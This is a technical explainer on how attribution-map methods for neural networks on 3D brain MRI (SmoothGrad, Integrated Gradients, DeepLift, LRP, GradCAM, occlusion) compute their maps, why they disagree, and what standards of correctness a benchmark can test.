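# Evaluating attribution maps for neural networks on 3D brain MRI: what ground-truth benchmarks can and cannot show

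## Brain scans, neural networks and the need to check explanations

An attribution map is an image that shows how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For a network that takes three-dimensional MRI scans of the head, the map has the shape of a brain. Researchers usually overlay it on the scan in colour, brightest where the contribution was largest. If a shrunken hippocampus led the network to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, for example, the map should be brightest over the hippocampus. There are many procedures for computing these maps, called attribution methods, and they can produce contradictory maps for the same network. Some researchers have therefore built tests with a known answer. They add artificial lesions to scans, or train a network to predict a quantity that depends on one chosen brain region, and then check whether the maps mark the right place.

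### From a scan to a prediction

An MRI scan is a block of small cubes called voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, each with one brightness value. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) uses scans with voxels one millimetre on a side. A standard block at that resolution measures 182 by 218 by 182 voxels, so each person's scan contains more than seven million values, many of them for the empty space around the brain.

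The same tissue can look bright or dark depending on the scanner's settings. In a T1-weighted scan, the fluid in and around the brain is dark and white matter is lighter than grey matter, while T2-weighting often gives the opposite contrast, as *Using magnetic resonance imaging to assess visual deficits* explains. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is a T2-weighted scan with an extra pulse that cancels the signal from the fluid. This makes damaged white matter stand out as bright spots, even beside the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain, but the cause of a spot cannot be determined from the FLAIR scan. The *Study protocol* of Insight 46, a British neuroimaging study, follows the usual practice of using T1 scans to measure grey matter structures and FLAIR scans to find white matter lesions.

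Heads differ in size, and people lie in the scanner at different angles. Before researchers can compare scans, software has to shift, turn and stretch each one to fit a common template, a step called registration. Teaching material from FMRIB (2026), an Oxford brain-imaging centre, classifies the transformations by how many numbers the software can adjust: six for a rigid movement, twelve for an affine one, which also allows scaling and shearing, and up to millions for a non-linear warp. The template is often one from the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) family. Siegel and colleagues registered their scans to it linearly, which brings all the brains to about the same size and position but leaves most differences in shape, such as unusually wide ventricles, for a network to find. An atlas then assigns each voxel of the standard brain to a named region, so that a researcher can measure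 how much of an attribution map falls on the left caudate nucleus, for example. Siegel and colleagues combined the Destrieux atlas, which covers the folds and grooves of the cortex, with a list of deeper structures to get 191 regions, counting left and right separately.

Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small three-dimensional filters through the scan. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the voxels under it, producing a new volume with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those volumes. The grid shrinks along the way, so later layers respond to larger regions of the brain at a coarser resolution. Finally, fully connected layers combine the results into a class or a number. *Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook chapter on machine learning for brain disorders, gives this as the basic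 layout. A network that makes a diagnosis converts its last number into a probability, while one that predicts an age or a volume outputs the number unchanged.

The weights in the filters start out random. During training, a program feeds the network scans with known answers, measures the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Siegel and colleagues repeated this step 150,000 times for each of their networks, with eight scans at a time, using a 50-layer design called 3D ResNet-50. Nobody specifies which part of the brain the network should use, and nobody can tell from the finished weights which part it uses.

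### What people want from a map

Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023) write in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that clinicians and patients want to know which features a model relies on, whether these are close to the way a clinician thinks, and if not, why not. These questions matter because a network can be right for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays depended on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart instead of on the lungs. Such a system can score well on scans from its own data set and fail at another hospital. An attribution map might expose the problem beforehand, provided the map is correct.

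*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, mentions several other uses. A doctor can check a single prediction against a map or use the map when talking to a patient, and a developer can use it to debug a model. A neuroscientist can test a hypothesis about which regions take part in a disease. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) say that recovering scientific or clinical insight that a model has learned in training is a particularly crucial need in healthcare.

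That last use is also the most demanding. A radiologist can check a map that highlights a tumour by looking at the tumour, but a researcher who hopes to learn something new from a map has, almost by definition, nothing to check it against. Even a correct map describes the network, and the brain only indirectly. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may need only the medial temporal lobe to perform at its best, so a blank elsewhere on the map does not mean that the disease has spared the rest of the brain.

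A few methods have dominated in practice. Siegel and colleagues used two literature surveys to count how often each method appeared in brain-imaging work with deep learning. In the older survey, by van der Velden and colleagues, GradCAM and its close relatives appear 23 times. GradCAM produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's convolutional layers, usually the last. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) appears 5 times, and no other method appears more than 3 times. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the voxels. In the survey by Nazir, Dickson and Akram (2023), *Survey of explainable artificial intelligence techniques for biomedical imaging*, GradCAM appears 9 times and LRP 3 times. SmoothGrad, which averages how strongly the output reacts to each voxel across many noisy copies of a scan, appears once in Nazir's survey and not at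 all in van der Velden's.

These numbers are small and some years old. Rahman and colleagues looked at some 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 and found a wider range of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, though GradCAM variants were still among the most common, along with LRP and Guided Backpropagation. They warn against reading the ranking as a recommendation, since researchers often chose a method arbitrarily or by rule of thumb, and free software made some methods easy to choose. In November 2026, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* still described GradCAM and its successor GradCAM++ as the most widely used gradient-based methods in medical imaging.

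### One network, two opposite accounts

The clearest example of how much the choice of method can matter is Siegel and colleagues' case on multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the white matter. MS leaves lesions that show up on FLAIR, and the ventricles grow as tissue wastes away.

The network predicted brain age, which is a person's age as estimated from a brain scan. Siegel and colleagues trained it on FLAIR scans of 26,686 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, none of whom had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. People with brain diseases tend to get predictions above their true age, and researchers commonly interpret the gap as accelerated ageing. This interpretation assumes that disease and normal ageing share some biological processes, and that a network trained only on healthy people cannot distinguish the effects of disease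 from those of ageing. Attribution maps should be able to test the second assumption. If the network treats the effects of MS as signs of age, patients' maps should show extra relevance (the value that a map gives to a voxel) exactly where MS has changed the brain.

Siegel and colleagues applied the network to 142 patients with MS and to healthy controls matched on sex, age, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. They computed maps for everyone with several methods and kept only the positive relevance, the part that pushed the predicted age up. They blurred the maps with a filter eight millimetres wide, because raw maps are speckled, and rescaled each one by its own 99th percentile so that people with strong values overall would not dominate the results. They then ran a separate regression at every voxel to estimate the effect of disease on relevance, holding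 age and sex constant. The final images show the difference between patients and controls only at voxels where it remained significant after correction for the huge number of tests.

LRP, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the backward pass) assigned more relevance in patients than in controls to the area around the enlarged ventricles, the corpus callosum and the white matter near the cingulate cortex. This would mean that the network treats the damage as a sign of old age. SmoothGrad, DeepLift (which compares a scan with a reference scan) and Input × Gradient (which multiplies each voxel's brightness by the output's sensitivity to it) assigned less relevance to the area around the ventricles in patients than in controls. If these maps are right, the network has somehow learned to discount the damage when it estimates age, which casts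 some doubt on the usual interpretation of brain age in MS.

Siegel and colleagues trained a second network of the same design from a different random start, with the scans in a different order, and the same split appeared, so the result does not depend on a single training run. It also does not seem to depend on the choice of statistics, since using absolute instead of positive relevance changed little, as did holding the predicted age constant.

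Siegel and colleagues think the two accounts cannot both be true. The methods do measure different things, but this does not explain why their maps disagree. SmoothGrad measures how much the output would change if a voxel changed slightly, whereas LRP divides up the output itself, so a region could account for much of the predicted age even though small changes there make no difference. But DeepLift and Input × Gradient also estimate contributions to the output, and their maps agree with SmoothGrad's.

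Looking more closely at the maps will not show which method to trust. Large ventricles are a well-known sign of ageing and common in MS, so a neurologist would probably find the LRP maps convincing. But SmoothGrad's maps also have a plausible explanation. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included people with undiagnosed or very early disease, from whom the network could have learned that such changes are a poor guide to age. Anyone who chooses between these explanations by plausibility is relying only on what they believed before they saw the maps.

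Statistical significance also favours neither side. It shows that patients' maps differ from controls' maps by more than chance, but not whether the difference reflects what the network computed. Suppose a method put relevance wherever dark fluid meets brighter tissue, no matter what the network computed. Patients with larger ventricles have more of that border, and in slightly different places, so their maps would show extra relevance there in every retrained network, and the difference would be highly significant.

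Taking a vote among the methods is no better, because they are not independent. Input × Gradient is mathematically the most basic form of LRP, yet its maps contradict those of the commonly used LRP variants. Rahman and colleagues advise against looking for what several methods have in common, because each captures a different aspect of the model and the overlap may only add confusion. They prefer benchmarking each method separately on many data sets. The University of Tübingen's project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (2026–2028) is meant to produce such benchmarks for brain imaging.

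### Why a good record on photographs is not enough

Researchers developed most attribution methods on photographs, where they can roughly check whether a map is right. If a network labels a picture "dog", a good map should lie mostly on the dog, and a person can draw the dog's outline to compare. The method that does best on photographs may not do best on brain scans.

Registration makes brain scans easier to work with than photographs in one way, because a given coordinate falls on roughly the same structure in everyone. This made the voxel-by-voxel comparison of patients and controls possible. In most other ways, brain scans are harder. Photographs tend to contain sharp-edged objects with recognisable parts, whereas the signals of interest in a brain scan are often faint and spread out. A white matter lesion is little more than a cluster of voxels that are too bright, and the deep grey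 structures blend gradually into their surroundings. Anatomy also varies a good deal from person to person.

The most awkward property is that distant parts of the brain vary together, because head size, ageing and the scanner each affect the whole image. Siegel and colleagues measured this for ten regional quantities by finding the voxels whose brightness correlated with each quantity across people. For the volume of the left hippocampus, only 11% of the significantly correlated voxels lay in the region's mask, which covers the hippocampus plus a margin around it. For the surface area of the left gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, the share was 6%. The left lateral ventricle had the highest share of the ten, at 42%.

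A network can therefore estimate hippocampal volume well by using the ventricles, which are larger and easier to make out, instead of measuring the hippocampus. If its attribution map highlights the ventricles, the method may have correctly shown that the network relied on them, or it may have assigned relevance to the wrong place, and the map would look the same in both cases.

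## How attribution methods compute their maps

To judge whether relevance over the ventricles is a mistake, a reader needs to know what the method calculated there. All the methods described here start with a trained network, one scan and one output number, such as a predicted age or the score for a diagnosis. Most run the scan forward through the network and then pass some quantity back from the output to the voxels. A few alter the scan instead, without using the network's inner workings.

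### A network small enough to work by hand

Two inputs are enough to bring out most of the differences. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two voxels. Two hidden neurons each compute a weighted sum and apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The output $f$ is the sum of the two neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2$$

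With $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the neurons have the values 1 and 4, and the output is 5. The only negative weight is the −2 between $x_2$ and $h_1$, so a brighter second voxel lowers the output through $h_1$ and raises it through $h_2$. The path through $h_1$ is twice as strong, so the net effect is a decrease.

### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each voxel:

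$$S_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For the small network, the gradient is 2 for the first voxel and −1 for the second. Brightening the first voxel by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2, and brightening the second by 0.1 would lower it by 0.1. Calculating the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to find how the error depends on the weights.

A gradient is accurate only for small changes in the input. If the second voxel brightens past 1.5, $h_1$ falls to zero and stays there, and the gradient jumps from (2, −1) to (1, 1), so the second voxel's gradient changes sign. Deep networks have many such switching points. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into one that people could not tell from the original, and the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. They suspected that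 these fluctuations cause the speckle in gradient maps, but allowed that the scattered pixels might matter to the network's output.

Their remedy is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the scan:

$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\eta_k),\qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

If the noise pushes $h_1$ below zero in a quarter of the copies, the average is (1.75, −0.5) instead of (2, −1). This average changes gradually as the voxels change.

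The user has to choose the number of copies $n$ and the noise level, which Smilkov and colleagues define as $\sigma$ divided by the difference between the brightest and the darkest value in the image. At a given noise level, one unusually bright voxel in an MRI scan therefore increases the noise everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and found that 10 to 20% noise gave the best-looking maps for photographs and that little changed beyond 50 copies. Siegel and colleagues used 20 copies at a noise level of 0.1, the default settings of their software.

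SmoothGrad assumes that the network's behaviour on slightly noisy scans is a fair guide to its behaviour on the clean one. Siegel and colleagues consider this assumption easier to defend than the choice of a reference scan, which several other methods require. Averaging can also be applied to methods other than the gradient, but *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad inherits the weaknesses of whatever method it averages.

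The sign of a voxel's gradient can depend on the type of scan. A voxel on a lesion may have a positive gradient on FLAIR, where lesions are bright, and a negative one on a scan where they are dark. Many researchers therefore take absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for a higher output and evidence for a lower one.

### Multiplying by the input

Input × Gradient multiplies each voxel's gradient by its brightness:

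$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For the small network, Input × Gradient gives $3\times2=6$ and $1\times(-1)=-1$, which add up to the output, 5. The method is based on linear models, where a weight times an input is exactly what that input adds to the total. In a ReLU network without constant terms (biases), the attributions still sum to the output. Most networks have biases, though, and their share of the output, which can be large, doesn't appear on the map. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows this with a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$. When the input is just above 10, the output is just above zero, yet Input × Gradient assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias. When the input is just below 10, the method assigns it zero.

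Multiplying by the input also makes the attribution zero wherever the input is zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the ball can never appear on the map, no matter how much the network depends on it.

Convention determines which voxels have the value 0. If we add 10 to both inputs of the small network and adjust the biases so that every hidden value stays the same, the output is still 5 and the gradient is still (2, −1), but Input × Gradient now gives 26 and −11. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* uses this kind of change as a test. Input × Gradient fails it, as do LRP and methods that use an image of zeros as their reference.

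### Integrated Gradients and DeepLift

Input × Gradient uses the gradient only at the input itself, where the function may be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient is also zero, even though the output is 1 at $x=2$ and 0 at $x=0$.

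Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that is supposed to contain no signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual scan, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each voxel has travelled:

$$R_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the input gets $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The contributions always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the contributions add up to approximately $f(x)-f(x')$ and adding steps if they don't.

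DeepLift also compares a scan with a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. It runs both inputs through the network and records how much each neuron's value differs between them. For ReLUs, it replaces the gradient with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. If a ReLU's input goes from −2 to 1, its output goes from 0 to 1, and the ratio is one third. Multiplying these ratios backwards through the layers gives each voxel a contribution. The contributions again add up to the difference between the two outputs, a requirement stated in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which describes an early version of the method.

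Because of this shortcut, DeepLift and LRP can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input. The first subtracts 1 after the first layer, and the second subtracts it before that layer. For the inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zeros, DeepLift assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. LRP's attributions also differ between the two. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions for both, because gradients depend only on the function and not on how a network computes it.

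Integrated Gradients has the stronger theoretical justification. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including equal credit for inputs with equal roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that such proofs always fix the class of methods in advance. The proofs also don't establish which baseline to use.

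### What counts as zero in a brain

The choice of baseline changes the attributions even in the small network. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and DeepLift both give 6 and −1, the same as Input × Gradient. If the baseline is instead an average person with the values (2, 1), for whom the output is 3, the first voxel gets 2 and the second gets 0. The second voxel still inhibits $h_1$, but it does so equally in the average person, so it does not contribute to the difference between the two outputs, 5 and 3.

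For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, since it contains no objects and the network's score for any class is close to zero. Brain scans have no obvious equivalent, because an all-black scan does not represent a healthy brain. If the network predicts hippocampal volume, no head scan can represent an absence of volume, and the output for an all-black input is an extrapolation far outside the training data. Siegel and colleagues object to a baseline of zero because voxels with zero intensity represent empty space or recording faults.

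In their pipeline, the software subtracts 232.55 from each voxel's raw brightness and divides the result by 414.41 before the network receives the scan. A black voxel therefore enters as −0.56, and an input of 0 corresponds to a raw brightness of about 233. The implicit baseline of Input × Gradient is thus a uniform dark grey volume, so the empty space around the head can receive relevance, while a voxel of that exact grey receives none.

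For DeepLift, Siegel and colleagues used the mean T1 scan of 10,000 people from the training set as the baseline, so the map describes how a person's differences from that mean contribute to the network's output. In a person with enlarged ventricles, the middle of each ventricle is dark, as it is in the mean scan, so it contributes little. The relevance should lie around the edge, where this person has dark fluid and most others have tissue. A voxel that is as bright as in the mean scan contributes nothing, even if the network depends on it heavily.

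The mean scan is also a compromise. Brain folds and ventricles still differ in shape between people after linear registration, so the average is a blurred image that matches no real brain, and the network's prediction for it may differ from the average of its predictions for the individual scans. Comparing each scan with many real ones would be better in principle, but Siegel and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for 3D data, and they call the mean an ad hoc choice.

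### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP passes the output itself back through the layers, and each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons below it. Let $z_{ij}$ be what neuron $i$ adds to the weighted sum of neuron $j$ above it, that is, its value times the connecting weight. In the basic rule, LRP-0, each neuron receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

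ReLUs pass relevance on unchanged. In the small network, the output of 5 splits into 1 for $h_1$ and 4 for $h_2$. The first voxel contributes 3 to the sum at $h_1$ and the second contributes −2, so the 1 unit of relevance at $h_1$ splits into 3 and −2. The 4 units at $h_2$ split into 3 and 1. In total the first voxel gets 6 and the second gets −1, the same as with Input × Gradient. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues mention that the two methods agree for ReLU networks in general, and that this casts doubt on the usefulness of the basic rule.

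They also describe a numerical problem: when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the relevance can explode. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\bigr)}\,R_j$$

This dampens neurons with weak sums more than those with strong ones and loses some relevance. With $\epsilon=0.1$ in the first layer, the small network gives 5.65 and −0.84, which add up to 4.81 instead of 5. Researchers choose very different values of $\epsilon$. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark on synthetic pictures, uses 0.001, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 to get smoother maps.

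The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by normalising positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Alpha2-beta1 sets $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. At $h_1$ it gives 2 to the first voxel and −1 to the second. Unlike LRP-0, it fixes the balance between positive and negative relevance in advance, so the second voxel would still receive minus the neuron's full relevance if it had contributed only −0.1. At $h_2$, which has no negative input, the formula as written turns 4 units of relevance into 8.

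The z-plus rule sets $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which leaves only the positive contributions. In the small network, all the relevance of $h_1$ goes to the first voxel, because the second one only inhibits that neuron. The relevance of $h_2$ splits into 3 and 1 as before, so the first voxel receives 4 in total and the second receives 1. The map omits the inhibitory path, so the second voxel appears as evidence for a higher output even though on balance it lowers the output. The total relevance is still 5, so checking that it adds up to the output would not detect this problem.

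Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) chose $\beta=0$ because they wanted to see the evidence for Alzheimer's disease in a particular patient. They reasoned that healthy tissue lowers the Alzheimer's score and that deeper layers cover large areas of the brain, so a higher $\beta$ could hide a small diseased area because its surroundings are healthy. This argument is sensible for a diagnosis, but when a network predicts a volume or an age, a feature that lowers the number explains the prediction just as much as one that raises it.

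Papers define z-plus slightly differently. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) keeps only positive weights and positive inputs, whereas the formula above keeps every positive product, including that of two negative numbers. The definitions are equivalent after a ReLU, which outputs no negative values, but they can differ in the first layer of a network that takes standardised MRI as input, because every voxel darker than the average has a negative value.

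The flat rule, finally, uses neither the values nor the weights. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among all the inputs connected to it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{R_j}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$. Both voxels of the small network would get 2.5. Researchers use this rule only in the lowest layers, where it spreads relevance evenly over the patch of voxels under each filter.

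Most applications combine several rules. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes the usual combination as the basic rule for the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones, with or without a flat rule at the bottom. Siegel and colleagues tested four such combinations. All four use epsilon in the last layer, which is fully connected, and either alpha2-beta1 or z-plus in the convolutional layers. Two of them use the flat rule in the first layer instead. Excitation Backprop, which began as a separate method, is equivalent to using z-plus in every layer, including the last. The last layer usually has negative weights as well as positive ones, so Excitation Backprop drops any feature that lowers the final prediction, whereas epsilon keeps it with negative relevance.

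The rules do not follow from a theory of what the network does. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), alpha2-beta1 became popular because it produced sharp, nice-looking maps of photographs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that it worked well on one image network, while $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ was more stable on a deeper one. Users also have to decide how to handle batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers. Siegel and colleagues used a standard conversion for ResNets that merges this step into the neighbouring layers. The conversion leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the map, because LRP can produce different maps for networks that give identical outputs.

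### Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through if the neuron was active in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also requires the arriving gradient to be positive, and otherwise sets it to zero. In the small network, the result is the same as the ordinary gradient because both neurons raise the output. If the output were $h_1-h_2$, the ordinary gradient would be (0, −3), but Guided Backpropagation would block the path through $h_2$ and give (1, −2). The method is intended to show only what activates the network's higher neurons. Its result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes, and later tests raised serious doubts about the method.

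GradCAM stops long before it reaches the voxels. It takes the channels $A_k$ of a chosen convolutional layer, which are the volumes its filters produce, one per filter, and computes how strongly the output depends on each, averaged over all $N$ positions $u$. It then adds up the channels with these averages as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(u)},\qquad S=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_kA_k\Bigr)$$

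Software then enlarges the result to the size of the scan. Because each channel has a single weight, the method treats a pattern as equally important wherever it occurs. This is exactly right if the network averages each channel over all positions before the final layer, and only roughly right otherwise. Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence that a brain looks young, so a map for predicted age can show only what makes it look old.

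The last convolutional layer is the usual choice, as a compromise between detecting complex patterns and locating them precisely. In three dimensions, the location becomes very imprecise. A ResNet-50 for photographs shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32. If a 3D version does the same, a scan of 182 by 218 by 182 voxels becomes a grid of about 6 by 7 by 6, or about 250 cells for the whole head. Each cell covers a cube more than three centimetres wide, several times the volume of a hippocampus. Enlarging the grid smooths the blobs but adds no information about where inside a cell the signal was.

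Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to simpler patterns, such as edges, which occur all over the brain. Siegel and colleagues computed GradCAM from four depths of the network to see whether a finer grid helps. They also tested Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the enlarged GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The multiplication restores fine detail, but only within the area GradCAM marked.

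### Altering the scan

Occlusion, the most direct method, covers part of the scan, runs the network again, and records how much the output drops. Replacing the small network's first input voxel with zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, so that voxel gets a value of 4. Replacing only the second raises the output from 5 to 6, so it gets −1. The two values add up to 3 rather than the original output of 5 because $h_1$ is off when the first voxel is gone, which leaves the second voxel nothing to inhibit.

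The method works with any model, but it is slow. In *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) mention that covering one pixel at a time takes several hours per image. Covering a brain scan one cube at a time, with non-overlapping cubes ten voxels wide, takes about 7,000 runs of the model. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that a very small patch cannot hide a whole pattern and a very large one is no longer local. If a network can use either the left or the right hippocampus, covering one at a time may not change the output.

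3D-ReX (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small set of voxels that is enough to produce the diagnosis. It cuts the scan into four blocks along two randomly chosen axes, masks parts of the scan, and checks whether the network still gives the original answer. It assigns a share of "responsibility" to the blocks that help preserve the answer and cuts them up further, and it discards the others. The search runs many times with different random cuts, and the shares accumulate into a map. Using eight blocks would be more thorough, but there would be up to 256 combinations to test at every step.

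Both methods have to fill the hidden voxels with something, so they also face the baseline problem. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried three fillings on a network that distinguished stroke patients from healthy people with 97% accuracy. Zeros produced explanations close to the stroke lesions, while patches from a healthy person's scan produced explanations elsewhere in the brain. When the filling was the mean intensity of the patients' scans, the search found nothing interpretable. A block of zeros is unlike any tissue, and a network may react to it for that reason alone, so closeness to the lesions is not enough reason to prefer zeros. The trial was small and the results were not scored numerically, so it mainly shows that the choice of filling can determine the result.

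### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, or how the output would change if a voxel changed, and so does Guided Backpropagation in a distorted form. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP measure contribution, or how much of the output a voxel accounts for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) draws the same line between LRP and sensitivity analysis. The small network gives these values:

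| Method | First voxel | Second voxel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | no meaning |
| Input × Gradient, LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5, the output |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLift, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | 5, the output |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLift, baseline (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2, the difference from the baseline's output |
| LRP with z-plus, Excitation Backprop | 4 | 1 | 5, the output |
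| LRP with the flat rule in the first layer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5, the output |
| Occlusion with zeros | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The network and the scan determine sensitivity, but contribution also depends on the baseline. Even with an agreed baseline, there can be several defensible ways to divide the credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley value, a method from economics, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, and gives them half the credit each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

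On a brain scan, the choice of method and baseline can change the map substantially, even when every map describes the network correctly. For example, a network might estimate the size of the hippocampus by counting the voxels there that are brighter than some threshold, with a gradual transition around the threshold. Voxels well inside the hippocampus are far above the threshold, so small changes in their brightness don't affect the count, and a gradient map shows only a thin shell at the border. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline marks the entire hippocampus because every voxel in it adds to the count. With a mean scan as the baseline, it marks only the places where this person's hippocampus is larger or smaller than average.

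## What it means for an explanation to be correct

All three maps of the hippocampus correctly describe the network, but a neurologist who asks whether a map is correct may mean something else, such as whether it marks the tissue that a disease has damaged. There are at least four standards a map could meet, and a benchmark can test only the one that its ground truth represents.

### Four standards

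Suppose a hospital scans most of its Alzheimer's patients on an old machine that leaves a faint bright band at the edge of the image, and most healthy volunteers on a new machine that doesn't. A network trained on these scans may learn to diagnose the disease from the band.

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, so a faithful map would mark the band. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A map that marked the hippocampus would be plausible here but unfaithful. The paper suggests that this may be the worst combination when a judge relies on a model's prediction. A doctor would be in much the same position, because the map would be a reason to trust a diagnosis that depends on the scanner.

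Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several measures that are not equivalent. One removes the inputs with the most relevance and records how far the prediction drops, while another keeps only those inputs. A third checks for completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies by construction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still described validating faithfulness as an open problem, because these indirect measures can lead to different conclusions.

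A different standard concerns the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, require that every input a method marks as important has a statistical association with the target, the quantity that the network learns to predict. They call this the statistical association property:

$$x_j \text{ receives importance}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

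An input must be associated with the target for a method to highlight it correctly, but the method may leave out other associated inputs. The bright band meets this standard because it occurs more often in patients than in volunteers.

But the band is not part of Alzheimer's disease, so a map that marks it fails a biological standard, which requires a map to mark changes that belong to the disease. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature salience* why a network can't make this distinction by itself. A network can exploit anything that correlates with the diagnosis equally well, whether it is a mutation that causes the disease, a change in anatomy that the disease causes, or an artefact. They mention that models have relied on artefacts such as chest tubes and the markers of portable X-ray machines. Someone who knows how the data were produced has to decide which associations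 are biological.

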